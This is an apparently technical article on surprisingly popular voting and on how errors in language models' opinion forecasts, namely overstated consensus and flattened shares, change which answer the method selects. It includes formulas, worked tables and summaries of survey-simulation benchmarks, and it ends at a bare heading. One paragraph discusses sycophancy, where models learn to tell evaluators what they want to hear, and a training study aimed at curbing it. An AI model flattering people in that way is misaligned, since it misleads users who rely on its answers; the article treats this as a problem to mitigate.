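# Consensus compression and uniform pull in language models' opinion forecasts, and their effect on surprisingly popular voting

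## Votes, forecasts of votes and the surprisingly popular answer

Surprisingly popular voting combines many people's answers to a single question. Each respondent answers the question and also forecasts how everyone else will answer it. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than the respondents forecast, even if another answer gets more votes overall. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* for cases when most people are wrong and a minority knows better. The outcome depends on the forecasts as much as on the votes, so anyone who takes the forecasts from a language model needs to know how such models misjudge opinion. A model may give the majority answer too large a share, or it may forecast shares that are too close to equal.

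The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is large and historically important, so they answer yes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) works through the case with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of respondents vote yes and 20% vote no. The yes voters forecast 95% yes votes. The no voters forecast 80% yes votes, because they know that most people will wrongly answer yes. The average forecast is then 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92% for yes, which leaves 8% for no. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it receives 20% of the votes, more than the forecast 8%, and it is also the correct answer.

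The vote share of an answer is the fraction of respondents who give it, and its predicted share is the fraction that a forecaster expects to give it. The surprise gap is the vote share minus the average predicted share. In the example, the gap is plus 12 percentage points for "no" and minus 12 for "yes". A forecast of other people's answers is also called a meta-prediction, as in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, which develops a confidence-based version of the method.

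Real respondents behaved much as the example supposes. When Prelec and colleagues asked 33 people at MIT the Philadelphia question, those who answered yes thought almost everyone would agree with them, and those who answered no expected to be in the minority. Both groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence did not overturn the wrong majority. The same people also judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The majority correctly said yes, the two groups' forecasts were roughly symmetric, and the surprisingly popular answer agreed with the majority.

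### Why the correct answer should beat its forecast

Suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and one in which it is not. In the first, 90% of people would vote "yes", and in the second 60% would, because some people there know about Harrisburg. A majority vote would therefore return "yes" in both worlds. Respondents know both figures but not which world they live in, so their forecasts of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) uses an average forecast of 80% for illustration. "Yes" wins if Philadelphia is the capital, because its 90% vote exceeds that forecast, and "no" wins otherwise, because "yes" gets only 60%.

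The proof for two options has the same structure. An answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false, because people vote for it when their evidence favours it. Each respondent's forecast is an average of the votes in the two worlds, weighted by the probability the respondent gives each world. A forecast for the correct answer therefore cannot exceed its actual vote, and must fall below it if the respondent is unsure. As a result, the average forecast underestimates the vote for the correct answer.

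Confidence cannot replace forecasts of votes, even when respondents reason perfectly. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence but different correct answers. On both, two thirds of respondents vote yes with confidence 2/3 and one third vote no with confidence 5/6. Only the forecasts differ. When the correct answer is no, yes voters forecast a yes share of 6/7 and no voters forecast 5/7, for an average of about 81%, well above the actual 67%. When the correct answer is yes, the two groups forecast 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, for an average of about 42%, well below the actual share.

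With two options, the surprisingly popular (SP) rule selects A if A's vote share exceeds its average predicted share, and otherwise selects B. One comparison is enough because the two options' surprise gaps (vote share minus average predicted share) are equal and opposite. With more than two options, the natural extension is to select the answer with the largest surprise gap. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in this form and applies it to answers from language models.

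The guarantee does not stretch that far. With more than two options, several answers can beat their forecasts at once, and a positive gap no longer singles out the correct one. Prelec and colleagues prove a result for several options, but for a different quantity, which they call the prediction-normalised vote. Write *v*(*k*) for the vote share of answer *k*, and *p*(*i*|*k*) for the share that voters for *k* predict, on average, for answer *i*. The normalised vote is then

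*V*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) × Σᵢ [ *p*(*i*|*k*) / *p*(*k*|*i*) ].

An answer scores well if its supporters predict the votes for other answers, while supporters of other answers underestimate the votes for it. With the Philadelphia numbers, "no" scores 3.4 and "yes" scores 0.85. The proof also requires that people who vote for an answer believe in it more strongly than other voters do.

This matters when a single outside forecaster replaces the crowd's own predictions, because there are then no separate forecasts from each camp. The sum reduces to one divided by the predicted share, so the normalised vote is the vote share divided by the predicted share. With more than two answers, "surprisingly popular" is not quite one rule, because the answer with the largest ratio may not have the largest gap (vote share minus predicted share). In an invented example, three answers receive 50%, 40% and 10% of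 the vote against forecasts of 60%, 34% and 6%. The second answer has the largest gap (6 points, against 4 for the third), but the third has the largest ratio (1.67, against 1.18 for the second).

### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume idealised respondents who report their votes and forecasts honestly. These respondents share a prior, meaning that before seeing their private evidence they agree on how probable each answer is and on how votes would divide if it were true. They then update on their evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and base their forecasts on the result. Some must hold evidence that distinguishes the true answer from the false one, but some must also vote incorrectly, because an answer that everyone chooses and expects others to choose is not more popular than forecast. Prelec and colleagues also assume infinitely many respondents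 whose evidence is independent given the true answer.

The method can still work when some of these conditions don't fully hold. People who find the forecast too hard to reason through may simply predict the vote in whichever world they think more likely, and the vote for the correct answer is still underestimated. People who give up and predict 50:50 pull the result toward the majority answer, and if everyone does so, SP selection is the same as majority voting. But as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out, the method breaks down if nobody knows the answer, if the people who know it cannot foresee that others don't, or if shared mistakes give a wrong answer more votes than predicted.

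A language model that supplies the forecasts is not part of the crowd, and nothing ensures that its forecasts reflect the crowd's prior. In the two-worlds example, the average forecast has to fall between 60% and 90%, because a forecast outside that range selects the same answer whichever world is real. A model that predicted the vote shares exactly would also be unsuitable, since every surprise gap would be zero and the rule could not select an answer. SP voting relies on forecasters who understand how opinion divides in each world but do not know which world they are in. Benchmarks that reward closeness to the actual vote therefore measure a related but different ability.

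### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 two-choice questions across seven studies. Three groups of students and other volunteers at MIT and Princeton each judged 50 statements about state capitals. Thirty-nine online workers answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists classified 80 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A group of art professionals and a group of MIT students each judged whether 90 modern artworks would sell for more than $30,000. Across all the items, the SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where the researchers also recorded confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote.

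The benefit varied with the material. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals and 14% on trivia, but the improvement among the dermatologists was not statistically significant, as Scientific American's *Hive Mind* noted. The art studies show most clearly how the forecasts help. Both groups leaned toward low prices, perhaps because they knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting strengthened that tendency. An average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Because the voters also expected few "expensive" votes, the SP rule needed only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

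Forecasts were flatter in the trivia study, where the predicted split fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. This left the SP rule few chances to depart from the majority. The comparison is confounded, though, because the trivia study was also the only one to use online workers, and the researchers had picked its questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. No study changed the forecasts while holding the votes fixed.

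Small studies can miss the SP rule's advantage over majority voting. In simulations with ideal respondents, Prelec and colleagues found that majority voting was already right 86% of the time. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the SP rule's advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of simulated studies. A null result from a few dozen questions is therefore weak evidence against the rule.

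### Two ways a forecast can go wrong

Consensus compression is a forecast error that overstates the majority answer's share and understates the minority answers' shares. The forecaster ranks the answers correctly but thinks the population is more united than it is. Uniform pull is the error of moving every predicted share toward an equal split, which understates the leading answer's share and overstates those of small minorities. The table applies a moderate amount of each error to an invented question with three answers.

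| Answer | True share | Majority overstated (consensus compression) | Shares flattened (uniform pull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 83% | 59% |
| B | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 17% |

Answer C needs more than 4% of the vote to beat the overstated forecast and more than 17% to beat the flattened one. With the same voters, the threshold for a minority answer is about four times as high under the flattened forecast.

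Both names are labels of convenience, and the research literature uses other terms. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, describe a model as overestimating or underestimating the homogeneity of a population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes model probabilities as much "sharper" than real opinion. Other papers refer to low entropy (little spread across the answers) or overconfidence. These terms do not always mean the same thing. A measure of spread can show that a forecast is too concentrated, but not whether it is concentrated on the right answer, and a model that puts 83% on answer B in the table has made a mistake that neither label covers.

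Recent models still overstate agreement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared pairs of human survey respondents, matched on sex, age group, education and region, with pairs of simulated people matched the same way. Both members of a human pair chose the same two policy options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played the respondents, the figure was 46% to 47%. Anyone who used a tally of those simulated answers as a forecast would expect far more consensus than exists.

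### Who votes and who forecasts

Language models can enter this kind of vote in several roles, and a forecast error does not mean the same thing in each.

In one arrangement, people vote and a model forecasts their votes. Gong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predict how 20 demographic groups answered 84 policy questions in a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They compared the forecasts with the real answers but did not select surprisingly popular answers. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes online deliberation platforms that predict how participants would have voted on statements they never voted on, and language models can also make such predictions. Many of these questions are matters of opinion with no correct answer. A positive surprise gap then identifies a view that is more common than the forecaster predicted, and the theorem about truth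 does not apply.

In another arrangement, models both vote and forecast each other's votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of five openly available models, for 125 votes per question, and asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes. Ai and colleagues never ask for a forecast. They calculate what each model's answer implies about the others' answers from how often the models' answers match over many questions. The predicted shares can still be wrong, but not because a model misjudged the crowd.

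The remaining arrangement has a model give its own answer and separately predict what its evaluators would answer. It is motivated by sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their judgments can teach a model to agree. Asking for the two reports separately might show where the model's own answer differs from the one it expects to please evaluators. In the paper's experiment, which comes close to this arrangement, each response contains a true-or-false answer and a forecast from 0 to 100 of how the group will answer, and a scoring rule called Bayesian truth serum turns the two into a training reward. However, the group consists of other responses from the same model. If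 the model instead forecast the answers of human evaluators, the voters and the people whose votes it predicts would be different populations, and the SP proof would not apply. A gap between the model's answer and its forecast could then come from information that the model has and the evaluators lack, or simply from a disagreement.

In every arrangement except that of Ai and colleagues, someone has to get a set of shares out of a model. There are three main ways to do it:

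- A stated distribution is a set of answer shares that the model writes out as percentages when asked for them.
- Simulated respondents are repeated single answers from a model playing members of a population, which the researcher counts up into shares.
- Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the option labels, such as "A" or "B", as its next word.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tests for AI models, calls stated distributions "verbalized". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) adds a variant of simulation in which the model writes 30 answers in one go.

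## How each forecast error changes which answer is selected

A biased forecast does harm only when it changes the selected answer, and a small bias often doesn't. Writing each error as a formula shows how large it must be to change the answer. Most of this section applies those formulas to votes, which are invented unless they come from a named study. These calculations show what an error of a given size would do, but not how often language models make one.

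### The two formulas

Let *p* be the share that an unbiased forecaster predicts for an answer, *p*′ the share that a biased forecaster predicts, and *k* the number of possible answers. Uniform pull turns *p* into

*p*′ = (1 − λ)*p* + λ/*k*.

The pull weight λ measures how far the forecast has moved toward an equal split, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Consensus compression raises every share to a power γ, the sharpening exponent, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

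*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^γ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^γ, with γ above 1.

The earlier table of three answers with true shares of 70%, 20% and 10% used λ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. With only two answers, compression multiplies the logit (log-odds) of a share, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by γ. An exponent of γ = 2 squares the odds, so a forecast of 75% (3 to 1) becomes 90% (9 to 1).

Neither formula changes the order of the answers, so a forecast with either error still shows which answer is most popular. The exception is a complete pull, which makes all the answers equal.

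"Unbiased" here means the average forecast that the idealised respondents in the SP proof would make, not the actual vote share.

### Two answers

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule selects the majority answer if its vote share is greater than its predicted share. When the forecaster correctly identifies the majority answer, uniform pull lowers that answer's predicted share from its unbiased value toward 50%, which makes the majority answer more likely to be selected. Consensus compression raises the predicted share toward 100%, which makes the minority answer more likely to be selected.

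It follows that each error can overturn only one kind of result. Pull matters when the unbiased forecast exceeds the vote, so that the minority answer should win. The biased forecast is *p* − λ(*p* − 1/2), and setting it equal to *v* gives the flip point:

λ = (*p* − *v*) / (*p* − 1/2).

Compression matters when the vote exceeds the unbiased forecast, so that the majority answer should win. Setting γ × logit(*p*) equal to logit(*v*) gives

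γ = logit(*v*) / logit(*p*).

In the Philadelphia example, 80% vote yes and the average forecast is 92%. The pull needed to make "yes" win is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. Compression of any strength would leave the result unchanged, because it would push the forecast for "yes" further above 80%.

The flip points depend on the vote as well as the forecast. In the table, the unbiased forecast stays at 75% while the majority's actual share varies.

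| Majority's vote share | Unbiased result | Error that overturns it | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | minority answer | uniform pull | λ = 0.80 |
| 60% | minority answer | uniform pull | λ = 0.60 |
| 70% | minority answer | uniform pull | λ = 0.20 |
| 80% | majority answer | consensus compression | γ = 1.26 |
| 90% | majority answer | consensus compression | γ = 2.00 |
| 95% | majority answer | consensus compression | γ = 2.68 |

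As the pull increases, the selected answer changes first where the vote is close to the forecast. Surprisingly popular voting continues to overturn a narrow majority that falls well short of its forecast until the pull is nearly complete. This helps because narrow majorities are the least trustworthy. In simulations that Prelec and colleagues ran with ideal respondents, a majority of 55% was not much better than chance, while a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time.

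When λ reaches 1, every answer has the same predicted share, so the surprise gap is *v* − 1/*k*. The answer with the most votes then has the largest gap, and SP selection becomes plurality voting. Ai and colleagues write majority voting in the same form, as the number of votes for an answer minus an equal share of all the votes. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) found something similar in human data, using a model that infers the correct answer from both votes and forecasts. When they removed the forecasts, the model's probability for "true" followed the share of people voting "true" almost perfectly, with a median rank correlation of 0.995 across seven datasets.

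Uniform pull can also come from how researchers process forecasts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues entered 50% whenever their software could not find a number in a model's forecast. If a fraction *m* of the forecasts is missing and the others average *p*, the overall average becomes (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*/2, which is uniform pull with λ = *m*. Missing values in 29% of forecasts would be enough to reverse the Philadelphia example. The same formula applies to people who give up and answer 50:50, provided that giving up is unrelated to how they vote. In the studies by Prelec and colleagues, 19% of art professionals' predictions and 56% of predictions in the trivia study were between 40% and 60%. Some of these people must have expected a close vote, so the figures overstate how many gave up.

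### The two-worlds example

A full example needs respondents who form their own forecasts. We can use the same two possible worlds again, where 90% of people vote "yes" if Philadelphia is the capital and 60% vote "yes" if it is not. We assume that both worlds are initially equally probable.

A "yes" voter has seen evidence that is more common in the 90% world. By Bayes' rule, this person gives that world a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% "yes" votes. A "no" voter gives the 90% world a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts 66%. Weighted by the share of each kind of voter, the average forecast is 73.2% in the 60% world and 76.8% in the 90% world. The actual "yes" vote is below the average forecast in the 60% world and above it in the 90% world, so SP selection is right in both.

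Uniform pull can change the selected answer only in the 60% world. There, the forecast for "yes" falls to the actual vote share of 0.6 once it has moved (0.732 − 0.6)/(0.732 − 0.5), or about 0.57, of the way to 0.5. Beyond that point, "yes" wins even though Philadelphia is not the capital. In the 90% world, the "yes" vote already exceeds its forecast, and pull only widens the gap.

Consensus compression can make the vote select the wrong answer only in the 90% world. If each respondent's forecast is too sharp, "yes" voters and "no" voters both predict more "yes" votes than they should, and their average forecast passes 90% when γ is about 1.87. "No" then wins, although Philadelphia is the capital in that world. (If the average forecast is sharpened instead, the answer flips at about 1.84. Pull gives the same result either way, because it is linear.) In the 60% world, compression raises the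 predicted "yes" vote further above 60%, so "no" still wins.

If either error is large enough, the rule selects the same answer in both worlds, so its answer doesn't distinguish them. That answer is "yes" under strong pull and "no" under strong compression.

The rule tolerates more forecast error when the vote shares in the two worlds are further apart. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) proves that ideal forecasts always lie strictly between those shares. For example, forecasts of 66% and 78% lie between vote shares of 60% and 90%. With these shares, an outside forecaster with no private evidence would predict the midpoint, 75%, if the worlds were equally probable. The selected answer then flips at a pull of λ = 0.6 or an exponent of γ = 2. McCoy and Prelec describe a question on which 80% of people would receive evidence for an answer if it were true and 70% would if it were false. The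 midpoint is again 75%, but a pull of only 0.2 or an exponent of 1.26 is enough to flip the answer. The rule tolerates little error on questions where knowledge is rare, because a few informed people change the vote only slightly.

### Which questions each error harms

When there are two answers and the forecaster correctly predicts which one most people will choose, uniform pull can do harm only on questions where the minority is right, and consensus compression only on questions where the majority is right. The overall damage therefore depends on the mix of these two kinds of question as well as on the size of the error.

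At their extremes, compression does much more harm than pull if the majority is usually right. Suppose the majority is right on 86% of questions, the figure from Prelec and colleagues' simulations, and the forecaster always names the actual majority. Complete pull reduces SP selection to majority voting, so accuracy is 86%. Extreme compression raises every forecast for the majority to nearly 100%, so the minority answer wins wherever anyone dissents. If no vote is unanimous, accuracy falls to 14%. If the majority is usually wrong, extreme compression does better than complete pull.

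Pull can even help when the voters don't fit the assumptions of the SP proof. Ai and colleagues give an example in which four models choose between two answers, with two models always right and the other two guessing. They derive each model's expected vote from how often it agrees with the others, with the positions of the answers shuffled. Majority voting, with ties broken at random, is right 7/8 of the time, and SP selection only 3/4. The difference comes from cases where both guessing models are wrong. The correct answer then gets two of the four votes, but it loses because the method expects about 2.3 votes for it, based on the two reliable models' agreement. Equal predicted shares would have produced a tie, so a flatter forecast is better here even though the original forecast involved no misjudgment.

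### How many votes a minority needs

Prelec and colleagues report the average forecasts of each camp, and these make it possible to work out what the errors would do to a real group of voters. Take one of two answers. Let *a* be the share that its own supporters predict for the rival answer, and *b* the share that the rival's supporters predict for it. If the answer gets a vote share *v*, its average forecast is *v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)*b*. The vote exceeds that forecast when *va* is greater than (1 − *v*)*b*, or equivalently when

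*v* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

In the two-worlds example, *a* = 0.22 and *b* = 0.66 for "yes", so the threshold is 75%, which lies between the "yes" vote shares in the two worlds.

The art professionals judged whether works would sell for more than $30,000. Those who called a work expensive predicted that 53% of the panel would agree, and those who called it cheap predicted 14% "expensive" votes. With *a* = 0.47 and *b* = 0.14, the threshold for "expensive" is 23%, close to the paper's figure of about 25%. The panel had 20 members, so five votes would be enough to select "expensive". The threshold would rise to about 40%, or eight votes, if every forecast had a pull weight of 0.5, and fall to about 6%, or two votes, if every forecast were sharpened with γ = 2.

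These thresholds use averages over all 90 artworks and would vary for individual works, but they give a sense of scale. The same panel would need four times as many votes to call a work expensive under the flattened forecasts as under the sharpened ones.

Forecasts in the trivia study were flat. People who answered "true" predicted 59% "true" votes, and people who answered "false" predicted 45%. The SP rule therefore selects "true" when it gets more than about 52% of the vote, which is almost the same as a majority vote. In the state capitals studies, the threshold was about 64%, because "true" voters predicted 73% and "false" voters predicted 49%. Most of the SP rule's power to overturn wrong majorities on the capitals comes from the 14 points between that threshold and 50%.

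### Why an accurate forecast is not enough

A forecast that matched the vote exactly would leave no surprise gap, and a close one leaves a gap small enough for chance to reverse. Suppose an outside forecaster in the 60% world should predict 75% "yes" votes but has partly guessed the result and predicts 67.5%. "No" still wins with unlimited voters, but with only 30, chance can lift the "yes" vote above the forecast, so that "yes" is wrongly selected. The probability of this is about 4% for a forecast of 75% and about 18% for a forecast of 67.5%, so halving the forecaster's error about the vote makes the wrong selection about four times as likely.

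This complicates the use of benchmarks that compare forecasts with actual votes. In the 60% world, the ideal forecast of 75% overstates the majority by 15 points, which a benchmark would record as consensus compression with γ of about 2.7. In the 90% world, the same forecast understates the majority by 15 points, which a benchmark would record as uniform pull with λ of about 0.38. Neither deviation is an error for SP selection. They cancel over many questions of both kinds, because the average vote across equally probable worlds is 75%. Overstating majorities on average is therefore better evidence of a harmful bias than an overstatement on any single question.

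### Three answers and two rules

The difference rule selects the answer with the largest surprise gap, and the ratio rule selects the answer with the largest ratio of vote share to predicted share. With more than two answers, a biased forecast can affect the two rules differently. Suppose answers A, B and C receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the vote, and the unbiased forecast is 70%, 22% and 8%.

| Forecast | A | B | C | Difference rule | Ratio rule |
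|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 70.0% | 22.0% | 8.0% | B | B |
| Uniform pull, λ = 0.5 | 51.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% | A | A |
| Consensus compression, γ = 2 | 89.9% | 8.9% | 1.2% | B | C |

With the unbiased forecast, B has the largest gap, at 8 points, and the largest ratio, at 1.36. Uniform pull hands the win to A under both rules. Under the difference rule, two answers *i* and *j* change places when

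λ = 1 − (*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ) / (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ).

The equal-split term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. A leads B by 30 points in the vote and by 48 in the original forecast. The uniform pull shrinks the forecast lead to 48(1 − λ) points, so A overtakes B at λ = 0.375. Under the ratio rule, A overtakes B at a λ of about 0.44.

Compression separates the rules. At γ = 2 the gap for B grows to 21 points and the gap for C to 9, so the difference rule still selects B. But the ratio is 3.4 for B and 8.5 for C. Two answers change places under the ratio rule when

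γ = ln(*v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ) / ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ).

For B and C this is ln(3)/ln(2.75), or about 1.09, so a forecast that is only slightly too sharp can make the ratio rule select the answer with a tenth of the vote.

The ratio rule favors rare answers because compression shrinks small shares by larger factors. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 divides the forecast for B by about 2.5 and the forecast for C by nearly 7, which multiplies their ratios by the same factors. A surprise gap, by contrast, can't exceed the answer's own vote share, so an answer with 1% of the vote has a gap of at most one percentage point, however low its forecast falls. The problem with ratios is worst when a forecaster predicts a share of zero, because a single vote then makes the ratio infinite. In a pool of 125 answers, the size Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used, one vote is 0.8%, and a forecast of 0.1% would give it a ratio of 8.

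As compression grows without limit, the difference rule selects the runner-up in the vote, provided that the forecast correctly identifies the leading answer and the vote is not unanimous. In the same limit, the ratio rule selects the answer with the lowest forecast share, provided that it receives at least one vote.

Uniform pull has the opposite effect on rare answers, making them less likely to be selected under both rules. No forecast can fall below λ/*k*, so an answer with a smaller vote share cannot beat its forecast or win. With five answers and a pull weight of 0.5, any answer with less than 10% of the vote cannot win, no matter how well informed its supporters are.

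### What happens to the original formula for several answers

The proof for questions with several possible answers concerns the prediction-normalised vote, which is built from ratios. The fragility of ratios is therefore not enough reason to use differences for every question.

With only two answers, the normalised vote always agrees with the SP rule, even when the forecasts are badly biased. In the notation used for the art panel, both select an answer exactly when *va* exceeds (1 − *v*)*b*. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which voters are asked which of two alternatives ranks higher. The correct ranking gets 40% of the vote, more than its average forecast of 34%, so the SP rule selects it. The normalised vote selects it too, because it scores 1.18 and the incorrect ranking scores 0.91.

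With three answers they can disagree, even when all the respondents are ideal. Suppose three worlds are equally probable, with the following votes.

| Correct answer | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 10% |

If C is correct, Bayes' rule gives average forecasts of about 51% for A, 44% for B and 5% for C. B's vote share exceeds its forecast by 6.4 points and C's by 5.0, so the difference rule wrongly selects B. The normalised votes are 0.75 for A, 1.19 for B and 2.14 for C, so the normalised-vote formula correctly selects C.

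The formula works because, for ideal respondents, its sum of ratios equals one divided by the answer's expected share of the vote before anyone saw any evidence. Prelec and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. In the example, the expected share for C is the average of 2%, 2% and 10%, or about 4.7%, and 10% divided by that average is 2.14. An outside forecaster who knew the three possible votes but had no evidence about the correct answer could supply the expected share directly. The ratio rule would then give the same result as the full formula without separate forecasts from each camp.

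Even modest bias in the forecasts can remove this advantage. If C is correct and every respondent's forecast has a pull weight above about 0.12, the formula selects B instead. If B is correct and every forecast is sharpened with γ above about 1.5, the formula selects C, which only 2% of people voted for. At γ = 2, C has a normalised vote of 4.7 against 1.6 for B, and the formula selects C in all three worlds. Grouping the predictions by the voter's answer does not prevent these wrong selections if every group makes the same kind of forecast error.

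At γ = 2, the difference rule is right in all three worlds, including the one it gets wrong with ideal forecasts. With these particular numbers, compression happens to lower the forecast for C just enough to give C the largest gap. An inaccurate forecast can therefore lead a rule to the right answer when an accurate one would not. For questions with several answers, the ratio rule has the better theoretical basis, but the difference rule is much less sensitive to forecasts that are too low for rare answers.

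Hosseini and colleagues avoid choosing between the two rules by comparing alternatives two at a time, since the rules agree on each pair. They ask people only for the most common answer, or for an order, and convert the replies into fixed shares. Their procedure adds a small uniform pull, because the algorithm records an even split whenever the answer someone names as most common is not in the pair being compared.

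### When the forecaster names the wrong majority

Some forecasts rank the answers in the wrong order, an error that neither λ nor γ describes. A model that correctly answers that Harrisburg is the capital might predict that most people will answer correctly too, and so forecast only 30% "yes" votes on the Philadelphia question. The actual vote is 80% "yes", far above the forecast, so surprisingly popular voting selects "yes" even though it is wrong.

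Making such a forecast flatter or sharper doesn't help. Uniform pull can raise the forecast for "yes" to 50% at most, and compression lowers it toward zero, so it stays below 80%. More generally, if a two-answer forecast gives the actual majority answer less than 50%, SP selection returns that answer for every value of λ and γ. Inverting the two formulas could not repair the forecast either, because they preserve the order of the answers.

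With three answers, the effect of a forecast error depends on the selection rule. In the earlier example, the votes were 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. If the forecaster swaps the two leading answers, predicting 22% for A, 70% for B and 8% for C, the difference rule selects A with a gap of 38 points, whereas it selected B with the unbiased forecast. If the swapped forecast is also compressed with γ = 2, the difference rule still selects A, but the ratio rule selects C.

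A forecast with the wrong leader is not always a mistake. In Prelec and colleagues' constructed question where "yes" is correct and gets two thirds of the vote, ideal respondents predict only about 42% "yes" votes on average, because they give substantial probability to a world in which one person in six would vote "yes". Their average forecast puts "no" ahead, which makes "yes" surprisingly popular. Forecasting the wrong leader makes the correct answer easier to select when the majority is right, but it does harm when the minority is right, because the minority's answer then gets fewer votes than forecast.

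## Benchmarks that ask models to state answer shares

Researchers study language models' errors by asking the models to predict the results of surveys that people have already answered. In several benchmarks, models state what percentage of people chose each answer, and researchers compare these percentages with the real ones. They usually report how far the forecast was from the real result, which does not show whether it overstated or understated how much people agreed.

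### How to measure a forecast's error

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares *P* and the predicted shares *Q*:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ|.

It equals the fraction of respondents that the forecast puts on the wrong answer, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The Wasserstein distance is for answers that have an order, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It is the least movement along the scale needed to turn one set of shares into the other. On a four-point scale, wrongly moving 10% of people from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as one step for each of them, and moving them to "strongly disagree" counts as three. The total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases. Surprisingly popular voting ignores the order of the answers, so total variation suits it better.

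Normalised entropy measures how widely opinion spreads over *k* possible answers. It is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ divided by ln *k*, which gives 0 if everyone chooses the same answer and 1 if the answers are equally popular.

Researchers also need a baseline for a forecast made without any knowledge, and most use an equal split across the answers. The table applies these measures to the invented three-answer question from earlier.

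| Forecast | A | B | C | Total variation distance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shares | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Consensus compression | 81% | 14% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Uniform pull | 59% | 24% | 17% | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Wrong majority | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The compressed forecast (γ of about 1.4) and the flattened one (λ = 0.3) are equally far from the truth, but their errors are in opposite directions. They can be distinguished by their entropy, but entropy cannot show whether a forecast gives the majority to the wrong answer.

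Real models can also make equally large errors in opposite directions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a survey question on which 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. All the respondents simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed, while 34% of those simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed. Both models almost never chose the neutral answer. If we treat its share as zero, each model's total variation distance from the human answers is about 0.30, even though GPT-5.4-mini produced no disagreement and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced more than eight times the real share.

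### Why benchmarks ask for percentages

Many benchmarks ask models to state answer shares because of results that Meister and colleagues published in 2024. They had five models predict how groups such as Democrats or women answered political and cultural survey questions and how interested they were in reading particular books. When the models stated percentages, their average total variation distances were between 0.23 and 0.29, better than the 0.36 for an equal split across the answers. When they wrote 30 sample answers instead, the distances were between 0.28 and 0.33. Token probabilities, available for three of the models, did worse than the equal split, at 0.46 to 0.55.

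Meister and colleagues concluded that models can describe a distribution of opinion more accurately than they can sample from it. They also tested models on a biased coin, where ignorance of public opinion could not explain the errors. The prompt gave the probability of heads, but the model's token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" did not match it. The percentages the model stated and the sequences of flips it wrote were much closer.

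Part of the extra error from sampling is due to chance, though. Even thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If this error and the model's own error combined as independent errors do, chance would raise GPT-4's distance from 0.23 to about 0.26, over half of the way to the 0.28 it got by sampling. Chance explains much less of Claude 3 Opus's increase from 0.23 to 0.33.

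In newer work, models still forecast more accurately when they state answer shares than when they give single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured the error in forecasts of an American social survey with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

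### SimBench

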